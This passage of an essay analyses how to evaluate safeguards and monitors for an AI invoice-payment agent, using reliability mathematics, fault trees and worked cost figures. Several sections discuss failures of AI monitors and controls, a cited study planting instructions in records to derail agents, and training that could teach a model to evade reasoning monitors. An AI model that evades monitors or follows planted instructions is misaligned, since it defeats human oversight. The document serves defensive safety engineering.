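The objection is stronger when the company has to decide whether to pay for a safeguard. STPA can show that staff may check less, but a list of worst cases doesn't show whether they will catch 50% of errors or 30%. To decide, the company needs at least a rough range for the share of errors caught.

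The company can start by calculating how much behaviour would have to change to reverse the decision. The invoice monitor remains worthwhile unless the share of wrong payments rises above about 9.3%, so a rough estimate of staff behaviour may be enough. The case for a second accountant is more sensitive, because the benefit would disappear if each accountant's catch rate fell from 60% to 37%. The company therefore has good reason to measure what people actually do before relying on a second accountant.

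## Whether a safeguard can be assessed separately

An accountant's accuracy depends on workload, habit and what colleagues do, so measuring it apart from the rest of the system has limited value. For a small program with one fixed job, however, there is a mathematical argument against the fourth premise, which is that separate analyses cannot express joint failures.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed the argument in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in mind. The station has two systems, or channels, that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The backup is hard-wired and does much less.

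An engineer could plausibly claim that a backup channel has no design faults, though nobody would believe this of 100,000 lines of software. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs, and "possibly perfect" if this might be true. The assessor then estimates the probability that the backup is imperfect, rather than how often it fails.

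### Why the two probabilities can be multiplied

Let pA be the probability that the main channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let pB be the probability that the backup, B, is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby prove that

P(both channels fail) ≤ pA × pB

The proof has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a working A or a perfect B would shut down the reactor.
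2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A fails. The probability of a system failure is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. Knowing that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails on this particular demand, so the joint probability is pA × pB.

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels, A and B, is a mistake because they tend to fail on the same hard demands. To correct for this, an analyst needs to know how closely the demands that are hard for A match those hard for B, and this is rarely known. But whether B is imperfect is a fact about the whole program, settled when the engineers finished building it, so it does not vary between easy and hard demands.

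*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) describes this as drawing balls from two urns. One urn holds a ball for every demand the system could face, and the ball is black if A fails on that demand. The other holds a ball for every program that a comparable team might have written for B, and the ball is black if the program is imperfect. The draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

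Suppose the company replaces its monitor with a short program that blocks any payment whose account number differs from the one listed for the supplier. Assume for now that every wrong payment has a mismatched account number, and that an assessor gives the program a 1% chance of being imperfect. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, at most 0.01% of payments, or one a month, would be wrong and get through. With the original monitor, the two separate figures of 1% and 10% allowed anything from 0 to 100 such payments a month.

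The figure of one a month is an average over all the programs the team might have written, but the company has only one of them. There is a 99% chance that its program never misses a wrong payment and a 1% chance that it misses up to 100 a month.

### What Littlewood and Rushby add back

Assessors don't know pA and pB exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If they see A fail in a test, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood what both channels were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby argue that these links can come only from causes common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. They argue that hard demands don't create a link, because a proof that B is perfect covers hard and easy demands alike.

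They put all the common causes into one probability, C, and assume that the system is certain to fail if any of them is present:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

If C is 1 in 100,000, pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000, and half of that comes from C. If pA and pB were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be only 1 in 100 million, but C would still keep the bound at about 1 in 100,000. The beta factor sets the same kind of floor on the failure probability of redundant monitors.

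Assessing either channel on its own does not give a value for C. Littlewood and Rushby concede that C is very difficult to assess. They take their value for C from the claim limits that British assessors often impose, which rule out claiming a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system.

*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) avoids C with a rule to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is below 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the claims gives 1 in 100 million, and adding the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. Adding the doubts is safe however they are related, because the chance that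 at least one claim is wrong can't exceed their sum.

The rule puts no limit on the failure rate in the remaining 15% of cases. The company could use the rule to support a claim about its monitor, but not to calculate an expected loss in euros.

### The price of the second channel

Either channel can also shut down the reactor needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby include this in a formula for the total risk per unit of time:

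risk ≤ c1 × d × (C + PA × PB1) + cA2 × FA2 + cB2 × FB2 × PB2

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c1 | Cost when both channels fail to respond to a demand |
| d | How often demands occur |
| C | Probability of a cause that defeats both channels |
| PA | Probability that A fails on a demand |
| PB1 | Probability that B is imperfect at responding to demands |
| cA2, FA2 | Cost and rate of A's needless shutdowns |
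| cB2 | Cost of a needless shutdown by B |
| FB2 | Rate at which B would cause needless shutdowns if it is imperfect in that respect |
| PB2 | Probability that B is imperfect in that respect |

A reactor with only its main channel would already have the risk cA2 × FA2. Adding the backup introduces the risk cB2 × FB2 × PB2, which Littlewood and Rushby call "an additional factor introduced by the decision to employ a 1oo2 architecture" (1oo2 means that one channel out of two is enough). Because demands are rare, d is small, which lowers the risk from missed hazards but not the risk from needless shutdowns, which can happen whenever the reactor is running.

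### Applying the argument to monitors

In what Littlewood and Rushby call a monitored architecture, one channel does all the work and a simple monitor can only raise an alarm, after which other systems ignore the working channel's output. The risk becomes

risk ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2 × PB2)

Here FA is the rate at which the working channel breaks a safety requirement, and c2 is the cost of a wrongful intervention. M1 and M2 are the rates of missed hazards and wrongful interventions, respectively, caused by anything the channel and its monitor share.

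For the invoice agent, suppose that false entries in the shared supplier list cause 20 of the 100 wrong payments each month, the same share that the replicas' common input caused. Suppose also that the new program blocks 198 correct payments a month, as the old monitor did. The new program is then certainly imperfect in that respect, so PB2 is 1.

| Part of the formula | Monthly figure | Monthly loss (euros) |
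|---|---|---|
| M1, false entries in the shared list | 20 wrong payments | 100,000 |
| FA × PB1, the agent's other errors | 80 × 1% = 0.8 wrong payments | 4,000 |
| M2, shared causes of wrongful blocks | none assumed | 0 |
| FB2 × PB2, the program's wrongful blocks | 198 × 1 = 198 blocks | 39,600 |

A mathematical proof that the program has no faults would remove only the 4,000 euros. The shared list costs 25 times as much, and neither inspecting the program's code nor testing it with an accurate list would reveal that cost.

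Separate assessment can still save much work. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aircraft guidelines suggest that a system needing Level A assurance, the strictest level, can combine a Level C working channel with a Level A monitor. Engineers then spend most of their effort on the part that is small enough to verify. But the claim made for the monitor may need to be much stronger for wrongful interventions than for misses. Littlewood and Rushby consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection good enough for misses, but suggest 1 in a million for wrongful interventions unless these have minor consequences or testing has shown that they are rare.

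### An airliner that ran short of fuel in the wrong tanks

On 8 February 2005, two of an Airbus A340's four engines lost power in quick succession, 11 hours into a flight from Hong Kong to London. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but it was in other tanks. According to SKYbrary's *A346, en-route, near Amsterdam Netherlands, 2005*, the crew only partly succeeded in transferring it manually, and the aircraft diverted to Amsterdam on three engines.

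Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one with the better health rating was in charge. Both had known faults. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the computer in charge calculated the right commands but could not send them, and this failure did not lower its rating enough for the other to take over.

A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could warn the crew if fuel ran low. But the AAIB's *AAR 4/2007 Airbus A340-642, G-VATL, 9 February 2005* (2007), the British accident report, explains that the flight warning computer ignored the device because it had determined that at least one fuel computer was still working. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a healthy fuel computer could measure fuel levels more accurately than the device.

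An assessor who tested the fuel-level device by itself would have found nothing wrong. It gave the crew no warning because its warning depended on the same mistaken judgement that had left a faulty computer in charge. If Littlewood and Rushby are right about the designers' motive, their attempt to reduce wrongful interventions created a common cause of missed hazards. CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* includes the recommendation that low-fuel warnings be independent of the systems that control and measure the fuel.

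#### A monitor that followed its rule

A monitor can also work exactly as specified and still give a wrong result. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays temporarily went blank.

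Littlewood and Rushby conclude that "perfection" cannot cover the choice of what to monitor. A roll rate is an indirect sign of faulty data and works better in some situations than others. Its accuracy must therefore be described by an ordinary failure rate, so the problem of hard cases applies here too.

The invoice program has the same weakness. If the agent confuses two suppliers with similar names, it may propose paying the wrong supplier at that supplier's correct account number. That payment matches the list, so even a program that checked the list perfectly would let it through. The assumption that every wrong payment breaks the rule was therefore false.

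### Which parts can be assessed separately

The vendor can establish how likely the program is to break its own rule, and the company can measure how often the agent makes mistakes, without either examining the other component. For a possibly perfect monitor, these two results are enough to put an upper limit on the probability of joint failures that have no shared cause, so premise 4 is too strong as worded.

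Separate analyses can't establish what the agent and monitor share, whether the rule identifies wrong payments, or what a wrongful block costs once it affects staff and suppliers. Littlewood and Rushby want engineers to settle the monitored property, the required probability of perfection and the costs together in the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. The analysis is joint only in that its parts belong to the same model, with shared losses and events, and different teams can supply those parts.

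### Can a language-model monitor be possibly perfect?

A safeguard almost certainly cannot be assessed separately for any task that requires a language model. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a single failure in testing rules out a claim of perfection. The original invoice monitor is known to miss 10% of wrong payments, so its probability of imperfection is 1. The bound is then 1% × 1, or 100 wrong payments a month, the same as with no monitor. The published guardrails have all missed cases when measured, too.

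A language model would be a poor candidate for a claim of perfection, even if it had no known misses. That claim needs a precise statement of what the monitor must do and strong evidence that it will do this on every possible input. "Block suspicious invoices" is not precise enough, and no practical method can prove how a large language model will respond to every invoice.

Language models may also respond differently to the same input. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat consistency across repeated runs as a separate part of reliability. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They studied agents, but a monitor built on the same kind of model could also be inconsistent. The company could remove much of the variation by fixing the model's settings, but the monitor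 could still make the same mistake every time it received a given input.

Zhao and colleagues offer a weaker standard, "quasi-perfection", meaning that a channel's failure probability is below some tiny value ε. They introduced it partly because testing provides surprisingly weak evidence of true perfection. A long run without failures may mean that the program is perfect, or only that it fails very rarely, and under their most cautious assumptions even infinitely many successful tests would not raise confidence in perfection. If pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

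P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB

For a reactor expected to face 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance that the channel never fails. A language-model monitor might conceivably be that reliable on a narrow task, but this would be hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that its monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 wrong payments, the company would have to see it catch about 30,000 in a row. At 100 wrong payments a month, the agent would take 25 years to make that many. The company could test the monitor on artificial errors instead, but these might be easier to catch than the agent's own.

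A better design would use a language model for judgements that need one, followed by a simple rule-based program. The program might be perfect with respect to its own rule, but the company would still have to measure the language model's contribution together with the agent.

### Simple fallback controllers

Runtime assurance is another way for control engineers to avoid analysing the complicated part of a system. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, well-understood controller serves as a backup. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. For example, a neural network might fly a drone, with a basic controller as a backup to level it out and land it.

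This goes further than Littlewood and Rushby's argument. If the switch always happens in time, safety doesn't depend on the complex controller at all, so nobody needs to know how often it makes mistakes. But the argument needs several assumptions:

- The engineers have correctly worked out the states from which the simple controller can recover.
- The decision module has accurate information about the current state.
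- It checks often enough that the system can't pass the point of no return between checks.
- The complex controller can't block the switch or use up power or computing time that the simple one needs.
- The system can safely remain under the simple controller for as long as necessary.

Several of these concern things the parts share. For example, a faulty altitude sensor could mislead the neural network, the decision module and the basic controller at once.

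For the invoice agent, the simple fallback is to hold the payment, and the point of no return is when the order reaches the bank. Holding payments protects the money whatever the agent does, but it protects suppliers only if the company rarely does it. If the decision module held everything, holding the 9,900 correct payments would cost 1.98 million euros a month at 200 euros each, about four times the loss with no safeguard. The cost of wrongful interventions therefore depends on both the agent and the decision module, even when protection against wrong payments does not.

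### Contracts between components

A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Each team can verify its own component against its contract. Someone then checks that each assumption is supported by another component's guarantee or a known fact about the environment.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | The invoice text is accurate | Every proposal names a supplier, an account and an amount |
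| Monitor | The supplier list is accurate and every payment passes through the monitor | No approved payment goes to an account that differs from the list |
| Bank connection | The monitor's approvals are genuine | Only the exact payment that the monitor approved goes out |

Writing these down makes gaps visible. Nothing in the table guarantees that the supplier list is accurate, so the company has to make someone responsible for it or treat a false entry as an event in the hazard model. Checking a contract might also have caught the mismatch that caused the CrowdStrike crash.

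The method works only if the contracts cover everything that matters. Teams usually describe the data that components exchange, but they may forget to record that two components run on the same server. The reasoning also must not be circular. If the agent's developers skip a check because they expect the monitor to catch bad accounts, while the monitor's developers assume the agent has already done that check, both assumptions are wrong.

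A guarantee that the safeguard misses at most 10% of wrong payments is usable only if the contract specifies which wrong payments it covers, because this agent's errors may be harder to catch than those in the vendor's tests.

In *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) doubt that ordinary interface contracts are enough for such systems. Goals such as "escalate appropriately" depend on context and on what happens over time, and failures often arise from the way planning, memory, tools and people interact. Mirto and colleagues recommend combining contracts that limit what an agent may do on its own with constraints while it runs and tests of whole scenarios. These conclusions are their interpretation of the literature; they did not measure how often contracts fail. A contract such as "never pay an account that is not on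 the list" would still be easy to check.

### Who checks the checker?

One objection is that evaluating a monitor because it can fail leads to an endless series of checks, since the tool that evaluates the monitor can also fail, and so can whatever evaluates that tool.

An analyst can include a monitor in the hazard model without adding a second monitor to the running system to watch the first. The analyst may make mistakes, and further analysis can't remove all doubt about this. Claim limits account for the remaining doubt by capping the credit a claim can receive, however much evidence supports it.

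When a company adds checkers to check other checkers, each one is usually worth much less than the last. If the invoice monitor fails open and its outages are unrelated to bad invoices, the outages cost the company an average of 2,500 euros a month. A program that detects them can save at most that amount. If this program works 99.5% of the time and fails independently, a third program monitoring it can save at most 12.50 euros a month, which is little enough that the company can stop adding checkers.

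The savings from each added checker would shrink less predictably if the checkers shared a cause of failure. A second program that watches the monitor from the same server might stop whenever the monitor did. It would then save almost nothing, and a third program on a different server could save more. The analyst needs to know about these shared causes to decide when to stop adding checkers.

### Is a larger model harder to get right?

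A model that includes the safeguard has more events, more connections and more places for mistakes. It may also give people false confidence. MITRE's fault tree, for example, was large but did not include the conflict behind the Überlingen collision.

Littlewood and Rushby consider dividing a monitored system into three parts (the working channel, the monitor and whatever the two share) and calculating probabilities over the whole. They decide against this and use M1 and M2 to account for all failures from shared mechanisms. This makes the model smaller, but an analyst still has to estimate M1 and M2, and has no basis for doing so without looking for shared mechanisms.

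The company can use the same compromise and leave the monitor's internal workings out of the hazard model. If the existing model has ten parts, adding the monitor as an eleventh creates ten new pairs to check for shared causes. Combinations of three or more parts could also matter, but the analyst can begin with the pairs.

Detail isn't worth adding to a model if it couldn't change the decision. The invoice monitor saves 410,400 euros a month on the original figures, so the company doesn't need to model a fault that could cost it 50 euros. But leaving the monitor out of the model doesn't make the remaining analysis more accurate. A simpler model that omitted the connection between the warning and the fuel computers would not have helped the A340's designers avoid the fuel emergency.

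### Do end-to-end tests suffice?

The company could also skip the hazard model and rely on end-to-end tests, which work well for frequent errors. The naive fault tree predicts that 10 wrong payments will get through each month, but 34 would get through if the agent makes most of its errors on hard invoices. One month of testing would normally distinguish these cases, as long as the company eventually learns which payments were wrong.

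Rare failures are much harder to measure, and an average can hide the most serious ones. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 demands. Confirming a rate of one failure per billion hours would take 114,000 years of testing. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average.

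The result also depends on which conditions the testers include. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 AI models on 618 tasks in simulated apps for things like email and payments. They ran each task without hazards, then with up to four hazards separately, and finally with all the applicable hazards together:

- Someone with no authority over the task asks the agent to change it.
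- A record contains a planted instruction to do something unrelated.
- A message asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- An action returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it took effect.

The average success rate fell from 69.5% without hazards to 31.3% with all hazards combined. Of the failures in the combined runs, 18.9% did not appear in any matching run with a single hazard. A tester who tried only one hazard at a time might therefore have missed these failures.

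Lia and Dipta describe the 18.9% as an upper bound, because they compared each combined run with only one run for each separate hazard. If an agent obeys a certain email half the time, whatever else is happening, then in half the combined runs where it obeys, it will have ignored the email in the matching single-hazard run. Those failures would look like interactions between hazards. Some of the 18.9% is probably due to this kind of chance.

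The four hazards separately reduced the success rate by a total of 67.3 percentage points, but together they reduced it by only 38.2, apparently because they often caused the same tasks to fail. Adding up the separate results would therefore have overstated the total loss and missed some of the ways agents failed.

Lia and Dipta studied hazards in an agent's surroundings and didn't add a monitor or replica, so their study can't show how often safeguards create new failures. It does show that an end-to-end test needs to include combinations of conditions. Four hazards can form 11 combinations of two or more, and of these Lia and Dipta tested only the one with all four. Ten hazards can form 1,013 such combinations, and testing them all would rarely be practical.

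A hazard model can help the company choose which combinations of events to test. If the model shows that the agent and monitor both depend on the supplier list, the company should test a false entry on the list together with a supplier's change of bank, and an outage of the list together with a batch of forged invoices. Testing during ordinary months might never include either combination.

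## Evaluating an added safeguard in one model: a worked case

Suppose the company already has its invoice monitor and is considering a second one from another vendor. Each monitor misses 10% of the wrong payments and blocks 2% of the correct ones, and either can block a payment by itself. An analyst can work out whether the second monitor is worth having in eight steps:

1. Describe the change.
2. Redraw the topology.
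3. List the new monitor's failure modes.
4. Trace the causes of failure that it shares with other parts.
5. Recompute the losses.
6. Compare the result with the best design that lacks the new monitor.
7. Vary the inputs that nobody knows well.
8. Inject faults to check the model against the real system.

### The change and the new topology

The description has to state where the system ends. The boundary shouldn't be so wide that designers have to answer for risks they can't control, as Long (2026) warns in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Here it includes the supplier list, the staff who handle blocked payments and the connection to the bank, but excludes the bank's own attempts to recover money.

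At present, each payment goes from the agent to the monitor to the bank. With the change, each payment goes to both monitors, and a voter releases it only if both approve.

A second monitor also gives the staff more payments to review. One monitor sends them 90 wrong payments and 198 correct ones each month. If the two monitors make errors independently, they send 99 wrong payments and 392 correct ones, so the queue grows by 70% and four in five payments in it are correct. Staff who spend their days releasing correct payments may start releasing wrong ones. The calculations below assume they never do, but two such mistakes a month would be enough to make the second monitor a bad purchase.

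### Failure modes and shared causes

| Failure of the second monitor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Misses a wrong payment | The company loses 5,000 euros, but only if the first monitor misses it too |
| Blocks a correct payment | The company loses 200 euros, even if the first monitor approves |
| Stops running and fails open | The company is back to one monitor |
| Stops running and fails closed | All payments stop |
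| Approves everything without checking | The company is back to one monitor and doesn't know it |

The analyst then looks for anything that could make both monitors fail on the same payment, and notes which kind of failure it would cause. A false entry in a shared supplier list could make both approve a wrong payment. A confusing note from the agent could make both block a correct one, as Zanolini found in his study of approval monitors. The failure of a shared server could stop both at once.

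Safeguards can share a cause of failure that doesn't appear in any wiring diagram. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI developer whose staff use a coding agent. In its model, one group of policy-makers sets the agent's permissions, the rules for human review and the thresholds for alerts. Over several months, they grant exceptions and remove alert rules that have never caught anything. Each change is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster, so controls that were once redundant begin to let the same problems through.

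Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that this drift happens at any real developer. But it could easily happen at the company. If one manager loosens both monitors after suppliers complain, both will miss more wrong payments at the same time.

### Building the fault tree from the architecture

An analyst can redraw the fault tree by hand after each change, but HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) automates much of the work. Papadopoulos and McDermid published the method in 1999. The analyst writes a short expression for each component, stating which internal faults and faulty inputs lead to each faulty output. A program then starts from the unwanted event and follows the connections backwards, replacing each faulty input with the expression for the component that supplies it.

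For the invoice system, let R mean that the agent misreads the invoice, L that the supplier list has a false entry, and A and B that the first and second monitors misjudge the payment. The expressions are:

- The agent proposes a wrong payment: R or L
- The first monitor approves it: A or L
- The second monitor approves it: B or L

Money goes to the wrong account only if all three happen:

(R or L) and (A or L) and (B or L) = L or (R and A and B)

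The minimal cut sets are therefore L alone and the combination of R, A and B. The second monitor makes a misread invoice less dangerous but doesn't protect against a false entry. This single point of failure appears in the algebra only because all three expressions use the same letter, L, for the false entry.

To add a component, the analyst writes its expression, connects it to the others and runs the program again. A second run, starting from "a correct payment does not go out", would show that either monitor can cause that event alone. But the program combines only causes that someone has written down, so its results would omit a shared server that everyone had forgotten.

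HiP-HOPS also needs a single failure probability for each component, and Tunctürk and colleagues say nobody has data sheets with these figures for language-model agents. In their study of chemical hazard pages, they therefore gave each agent a range of failure probabilities. They wrote the failure expression by hand and evaluated it as a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of each event from the events that lead to it. They say two other 2026 projects also use Bayesian networks for AI workflows but assume that the rule for combining results never fails.

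Tunctürk and colleagues propose replacing the handwritten expression with the output of HiP-HOPS-LLM. This tool can derive the failure logic from a workflow built in LangGraph, a software framework for AI agents. It could also include the fallback for a missing answer, which their handwritten version left out. They leave this to future work, so their results don't show how accurately the tool captures a real workflow.

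### Recomputing the losses

With one monitor, the company loses 89,600 euros a month.

If the two monitors make errors independently, both miss 1% of the 100 wrong payments, and at least one blocks 3.96% of the 9,900 correct ones:

- Misses: 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 5,000 euros
- Wrongful blocks: 9,900 × (1 − 0.98²) × 200 = 78,408 euros

The total is 83,408 euros. The second monitor stops nine more wrong payments, which saves 45,000 euros, and causes 194 more wrongful blocks, which cost 38,808. The net gain is 6,192 euros a month, so the company should buy the monitor if it costs less than that per month.

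Now suppose that 30% of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause. That cause makes both monitors miss 3% of the wrong payments. On the other 97%, each monitor misses independently at a rate that keeps its overall miss rate at 10%:

(0.1 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 7.22%

Both monitors therefore miss

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0722² ≈ 3.505%

This formula is a slightly more exact version of the beta-factor formula that gave a total of 95,858 euros. Misses now cost 17,526 euros and wrongful blocks still cost 78,408 euros, for a total of 95,934 euros, so the company should not buy the monitor.

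Finally, suppose that 30% of each monitor's wrongful blocks also come from a shared cause. That cause makes both monitors block 0.6% of the correct payments, and each blocks about 1.41% of the rest independently:

- Both block: 0.006 + 0.994 × 0.0141² ≈ 0.62%
- At least one blocks: 2% + 2% − 0.62% ≈ 3.38%

Together the monitors block about 335 correct payments instead of 392, because they now often delay the same payment. This lowers the cost of wrongful blocks to about 66,930 euros and the total to about 84,455 euros, so the monitor is again worth buying.

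The decision has reversed twice although neither monitor's own error rates have changed, so the company has to measure shared misses and shared wrongful blocks separately.

The rule for combining the verdicts matters just as much. The last column below shows the monthly loss in euros if the company stops a payment only when both monitors object:

| Misses | Wrongful blocks | Either may block | Both must object |
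|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 83,408 | 95,792 |
| 30% shared | Independent | 95,934 | 83,266 |
| Independent | 30% shared | 71,930 | 107,270 |
| 30% shared | 30% shared | 84,455 | 94,744 |

In the second row, the company would do well to buy the second monitor and change the rule.

### The best design without the second monitor

Instead of adding a second monitor, the company could improve the existing one. If that monitor missed 8.7% of wrong payments instead of 10%, or wrongly blocked 1.6% of correct ones instead of 2%, the company would lose less than with two independent monitors. Giving the existing monitor better evidence might achieve this more cheaply, and it would add no new component.

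The comparison also has to include outages. If the second monitor is down 0.5% of the time and fails closed, it would hold up about 50 correct payments a month. At 200 euros each, the total loss would rise from 83,408 to about 92,900 euros, which is more than with one monitor. If it fails open, the company relies on one monitor for a few hours, which costs about 31 euros a month. Even if a short delay costs less than 200 euros, the choice between fail-open and fail-closed could determine whether the second monitor is worth buying.

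### Using ranges for uncertain inputs

A vendor can measure its monitor's miss rate on test payments, but several other inputs depend on the company's own system. Companies rarely know how often two monitors fail together, whether outages coincide with bad invoices, or how staff behave once a second check exists.

The analyst can give each of these inputs a range. Suppose between none and half of the misses are shared, and the same for wrongful blocks. The loss rises with shared misses and falls with shared wrongful blocks, so the analyst needs to calculate only the two extreme combinations. The loss is 64,200 euros if no misses and half of the wrongful blocks are shared, and 104,724 euros if half of the misses and no wrongful blocks are shared. The loss with one monitor is 89,600 euros, which lies between these figures, so this evidence can't justify either decision.

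Break-even points show which measurements would help:

- If wrongful blocks are independent, the second monitor pays for itself only when less than about 15% of misses are shared.
- If 30% of misses are shared, it pays for itself only when more than about 17% of wrongful blocks are shared.
- If all errors are independent, it stops paying for itself when a wrongful block costs more than 232 euros, or when fewer than 0.86% of the agent's payments are wrong.

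The mix of easy and hard invoices is also uncertain. Tunctürk and colleagues give a formula for turning a usage log into a range. If m of the M invoices in the log are hard, the expected share of hard invoices lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

Here s works like a number of extra invoices that the company knows nothing about. The lower end comes from counting them all as easy, and the upper end from counting them all as hard.

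With s set to 2 and a log of 20 invoices, 4 of them hard, the estimated share of hard invoices ranges from 18% to 27%. At the earlier error rates for hard and easy invoices, a single monitor would let through 31 to 46 wrong payments a month. With 40 hard invoices in a log of 200, that range narrows to 34 or 35 payments. These ranges leave out sampling error, so the total uncertainty is larger.

The company can also use the width of a range to decide what to investigate next. When Tunctürk and colleagues let the usage mix vary widely, the range for their voting system widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of that width still came from limited testing of the agents, so more testing would have narrowed the range more than collecting usage logs.

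### Injecting faults

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault and watch what the system does. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) used a hazard analysis to decide which faults to inject. They applied the hazard analysis method STPA to a simulated emergency braking system for cars to find unsafe commands, such as braking too late. They traced these commands to bad sensor data, flaws in the control program and problems in the network between components, and designed a type of monitor for each cause. They then injected hazards into the simulation to evaluate the monitors.

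The company could do the same in a copy of its payment system that has no connection to the bank:

| Injected fault | What the hazard model predicts | What another result might mean |
|---|---|---|
| A false entry in the supplier list | Both monitors approve the wrong payment | The second monitor uses another source, so the two share fewer misses |
| The second monitor stops | Payments continue under the first monitor | The system fails closed by accident |
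| The second monitor answers too late | The voter treats it as an outage | The voter has a failure mode that nobody listed |
| A monitor blocks a payment | The agent waits for staff | The agent resubmits the payment until it gets through |

Such tests check the model's structure but don't supply its probabilities. The company could estimate those by running the second monitor for a while without letting it block anything and comparing its verdicts with the first monitor's.

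One month would be enough to measure shared wrongful blocks. Out of 9,900 correct payments, both monitors would object to about 4 if their errors were independent and about 61 if 30% were shared. Shared misses would take much longer to measure, because the agent makes only 100 wrong payments a month. On average, both monitors would miss one of these if their misses were independent and 3.5 if 30% were shared. Even with 30% shared, about one month in three would have two joint misses or fewer.

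With 1,000 wrong payments, the expected numbers are 10 and 35, which are much easier to tell apart. The agent would take ten months to make that many, so the company might replay old ones from its records, although it could use only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

### When to evaluate again

Tunctürk and colleagues suggest running the assessment again whenever the model version, the prompt (the written instructions for the AI model) or the usage mix changes. A change to a data source, permission or fallback can alter the topology, so it belongs on the list too:

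| Change | What it could alter in the invoice system |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which invoices the agent and the monitors find hard |
| Prompt | How readily a monitor blocks, and what evidence it relies on |
| Data source | Which causes of failure the monitors share |
| Permission | Whether the agent can reach the bank without passing the monitors |
| Fallback | What happens to payments during an outage |
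| Usage mix | The share of hard invoices, and so the agent's error rate |

A new model version needs particular attention because, as Carlucci and colleagues observe, an agent's behaviour can change overnight when its developer replaces the model, while the monitors remain calibrated to the old one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real example in which a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

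Slow changes are easier to overlook because no single event shows that a new evaluation is due. Carlucci and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent writes code and tests that later become the standard for judging its work. The invoice monitors could develop the same problem if they learned what a normal payment looks like from payments they had already approved. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking measures such as the time from alert to intervention, reviewer workload, and the number and age of permission exceptions.

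Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, only 14 focused mainly on whether a validation remains sound over time. Medical device regulation offers a partial model. The US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer states in advance what it intends to change in an AI-enabled device and how it will test each change. The company could write a similar plan for its monitors.

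### What AI developers publish

A safety case for an AI system would be a natural place to analyse the system together with its monitors. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems is still young.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

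The proposal includes several steps of the procedure. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the author's role must write a dissent report looking for weaknesses in the argument. Several senior leaders can each veto the run. A new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, is a trigger for re-evaluation, and OpenAI is then to start a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

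The proposal also addresses the risk that training can make a monitor less effective. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the programs that grade a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitors that read this reasoning. The article adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside OpenAI.

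#### Do the monitors appear as fallible components?

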